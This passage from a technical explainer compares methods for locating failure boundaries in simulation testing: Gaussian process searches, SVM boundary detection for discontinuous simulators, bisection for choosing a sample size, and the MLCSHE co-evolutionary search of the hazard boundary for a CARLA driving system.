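With 400 points, the average r has to fall to 0.0025 per cent before the search stops, and Ishibashi and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to run longer than necessary. The guarantee can still fail, because the probabilities come from the Gaussian process itself. If its length scale is too long, every r near a small hidden failure region may be tiny, and the search will stop with a 99 per cent guarantee that doesn't hold.

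### When the output jumps

Many failures are abrupt. At the four-way stop in CARLA, a tiny difference in position could determine whether the car got through or hit another vehicle, and a score such as the final distance between them would jump. A smooth model blurs such a jump. The simulator's output may also jump from below the target value to above it without equalling it, so there is no contour at that value.

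Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, recommend discarding each test's score and keeping only which side of the target it falls on. They use a *support vector machine*, a classifier that draws the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups of tests. Their method generates many candidate tests by moving along the estimated boundary, then picks a few that are far from each other and from earlier tests, since always testing the points nearest the boundary tends to cluster the tests in one place.

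The new method was compared with a Gaussian process search that used the straddle score. In one problem, a ball rolls over a surface with two hollows, and three parameters determine which hollow it ends up in: its starting speed, its friction and the bounciness of the walls. The straddle search did well at first but never reached an F1 score of 0.97 within 250 runs, while the classifiers did. In a model of a genetic switch with four parameters, the straddle search didn't reach 0.95 from any of 200 starting sets, and only the new method reached 0.99 with any regularity.

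This is consistent with the good results of Bayesian Safety Validation on sharp-edged squares. Moss and colleagues also gave their model only passes and failures, and they had 999 runs for two parameters. A numerical score usually carries more information than a pass/fail verdict, but it can be a disadvantage if it jumps at the boundary.

Betti and colleagues treat the simulator as deterministic and leave noise for later work. They also acknowledge that their method refines a boundary the initial tests have already found and may miss a separate one. A tester who suspects several failure regions still has to set aside some tests for exploration.

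### Is a surface model worth it for one parameter?

For a single monotone parameter, bisection with repeated runs is the natural alternative to a Gaussian process. Olaniran and colleagues compared the two methods in a search for the smallest adequate dataset for a medical prediction model. They gave each method a budget of 1,000 simulated model fits, with 20 at each sample size it tried, and repeated every search 100 times. The Gaussian process usually gave steadier answers than bisection.

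One of the harder cases was a model with 100 predictors for a condition that affects 5 per cent of people. The average recommended sample size was between 3,100 and 3,200 people with every method. But the recommendations had a standard deviation of 8.2 per cent of that average with bisection and 1.5 per cent with the Gaussian process. A hybrid that bisected first and then switched to a Gaussian process was no more consistent than bisection, at 9.9 per cent.

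The advantage was much smaller for another measure of quality, the calibration slope, which shows whether predicted risks are too extreme. With ten predictors and the same rare condition, the figures were 30 per cent for bisection, 25 for the Gaussian process and 23 for the hybrid.

Part of the gap probably comes from bisection leaving most of its 1,000 fits unused. Twelve halvings reduce a range of 4,000 sample sizes to one, and at 20 fits each they use only 240. Using 80 fits per midpoint would have halved the noise at each step. The Gaussian process uses all the fits without such planning, since every fit improves the same curve. The search still depends on monotonicity, though, because all three methods begin by doubling or halving the sample size until they have a bracket. Olaniran and colleagues warn that this can fail if performance ever drops as the sample grows.

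### Searching 29 dimensions without a surface

A surface model becomes impractical when there are dozens of parameters. Even two values for each of 29 parameters make 537 million combinations, and a few thousand tests leave nearly every point far from its nearest neighbour. The tester can then collect a varied set of points near the boundary instead of mapping all of it.

*Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search* (Sharifi, Shin and colleagues, 2023) maps such a boundary for the obstacle detector of the Pylot driving system in the CARLA simulator. Its method, MLCSHE, replaces the detector's output with invented detections, rather than testing a particular detector, to find which mistakes, in which situations, bring the car within 1.5 metres of the vehicle in front. Seven parameters describe the situation, including the weather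 and the road, and 11 describe each of two false obstacles. A safety monitor could use the results to recognise dangerous combinations of mistakes and situations while the car is driving.

MLCSHE is an evolutionary algorithm, so it keeps the better candidates, mixes their features and changes some at random. It evolves situations and detector outputs as two separate populations and pairs them to make complete tests. Each candidate gets the score of its best pairing, so one poor pairing doesn't eliminate a useful situation.

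Because CARLA's results vary between runs, Sharifi and colleagues define the boundary as the place where the probability of an unsafe test is 10 per cent. To estimate that probability at a point, they pool all the tests within a certain distance and calculate a confidence interval. The score is the distance from 10 per cent to the farther end of the interval, divided by 0.9, and lower is better. For example, an interval from 10 to 20 per cent scores 0.11. The method fits no surface, but it still relies on a local form of smoothness, because pooling treats tests within that distance as comparable.

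Random search, an ordinary genetic algorithm and MLCSHE each ran ten times, with about 1,300 simulations per run. The table shows the average number of distinct boundary points found, where any two points had to differ by more than 20 per cent of the maximum possible distance.

| Score required | Random search | Genetic algorithm | MLCSHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| below 0.03 | 0 | 3.8 | 0 |
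| below 0.05 | 0 | 9.2 | 19.4 |
| below 0.10 | 0.5 | 18.8 | 57.5 |
| below 0.20 | 17.0 | 29.8 | 101.6 |

The first two rows follow largely from the usual formula for a 95 per cent confidence interval. A score below 0.01 requires more than 4,000 tests in one neighbourhood, over three times the budget. A score below 0.03 requires about 470. The genetic algorithm reached that score by concentrating its tests in a few places, while MLCSHE spread them out. At 0.10, where about 43 tests are enough, spreading them out worked better, and MLCSHE found three times as many distinct points.

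MLCSHE was still finding new boundary points when its budget ran out after 1,300 simulations of about five minutes each. Mukai and colleagues deal with the same shortage of runs by first screening candidates in many directions with a few simulations each. They then use the remaining simulations on the promising candidates, taking smaller steps as they approach the boundary.
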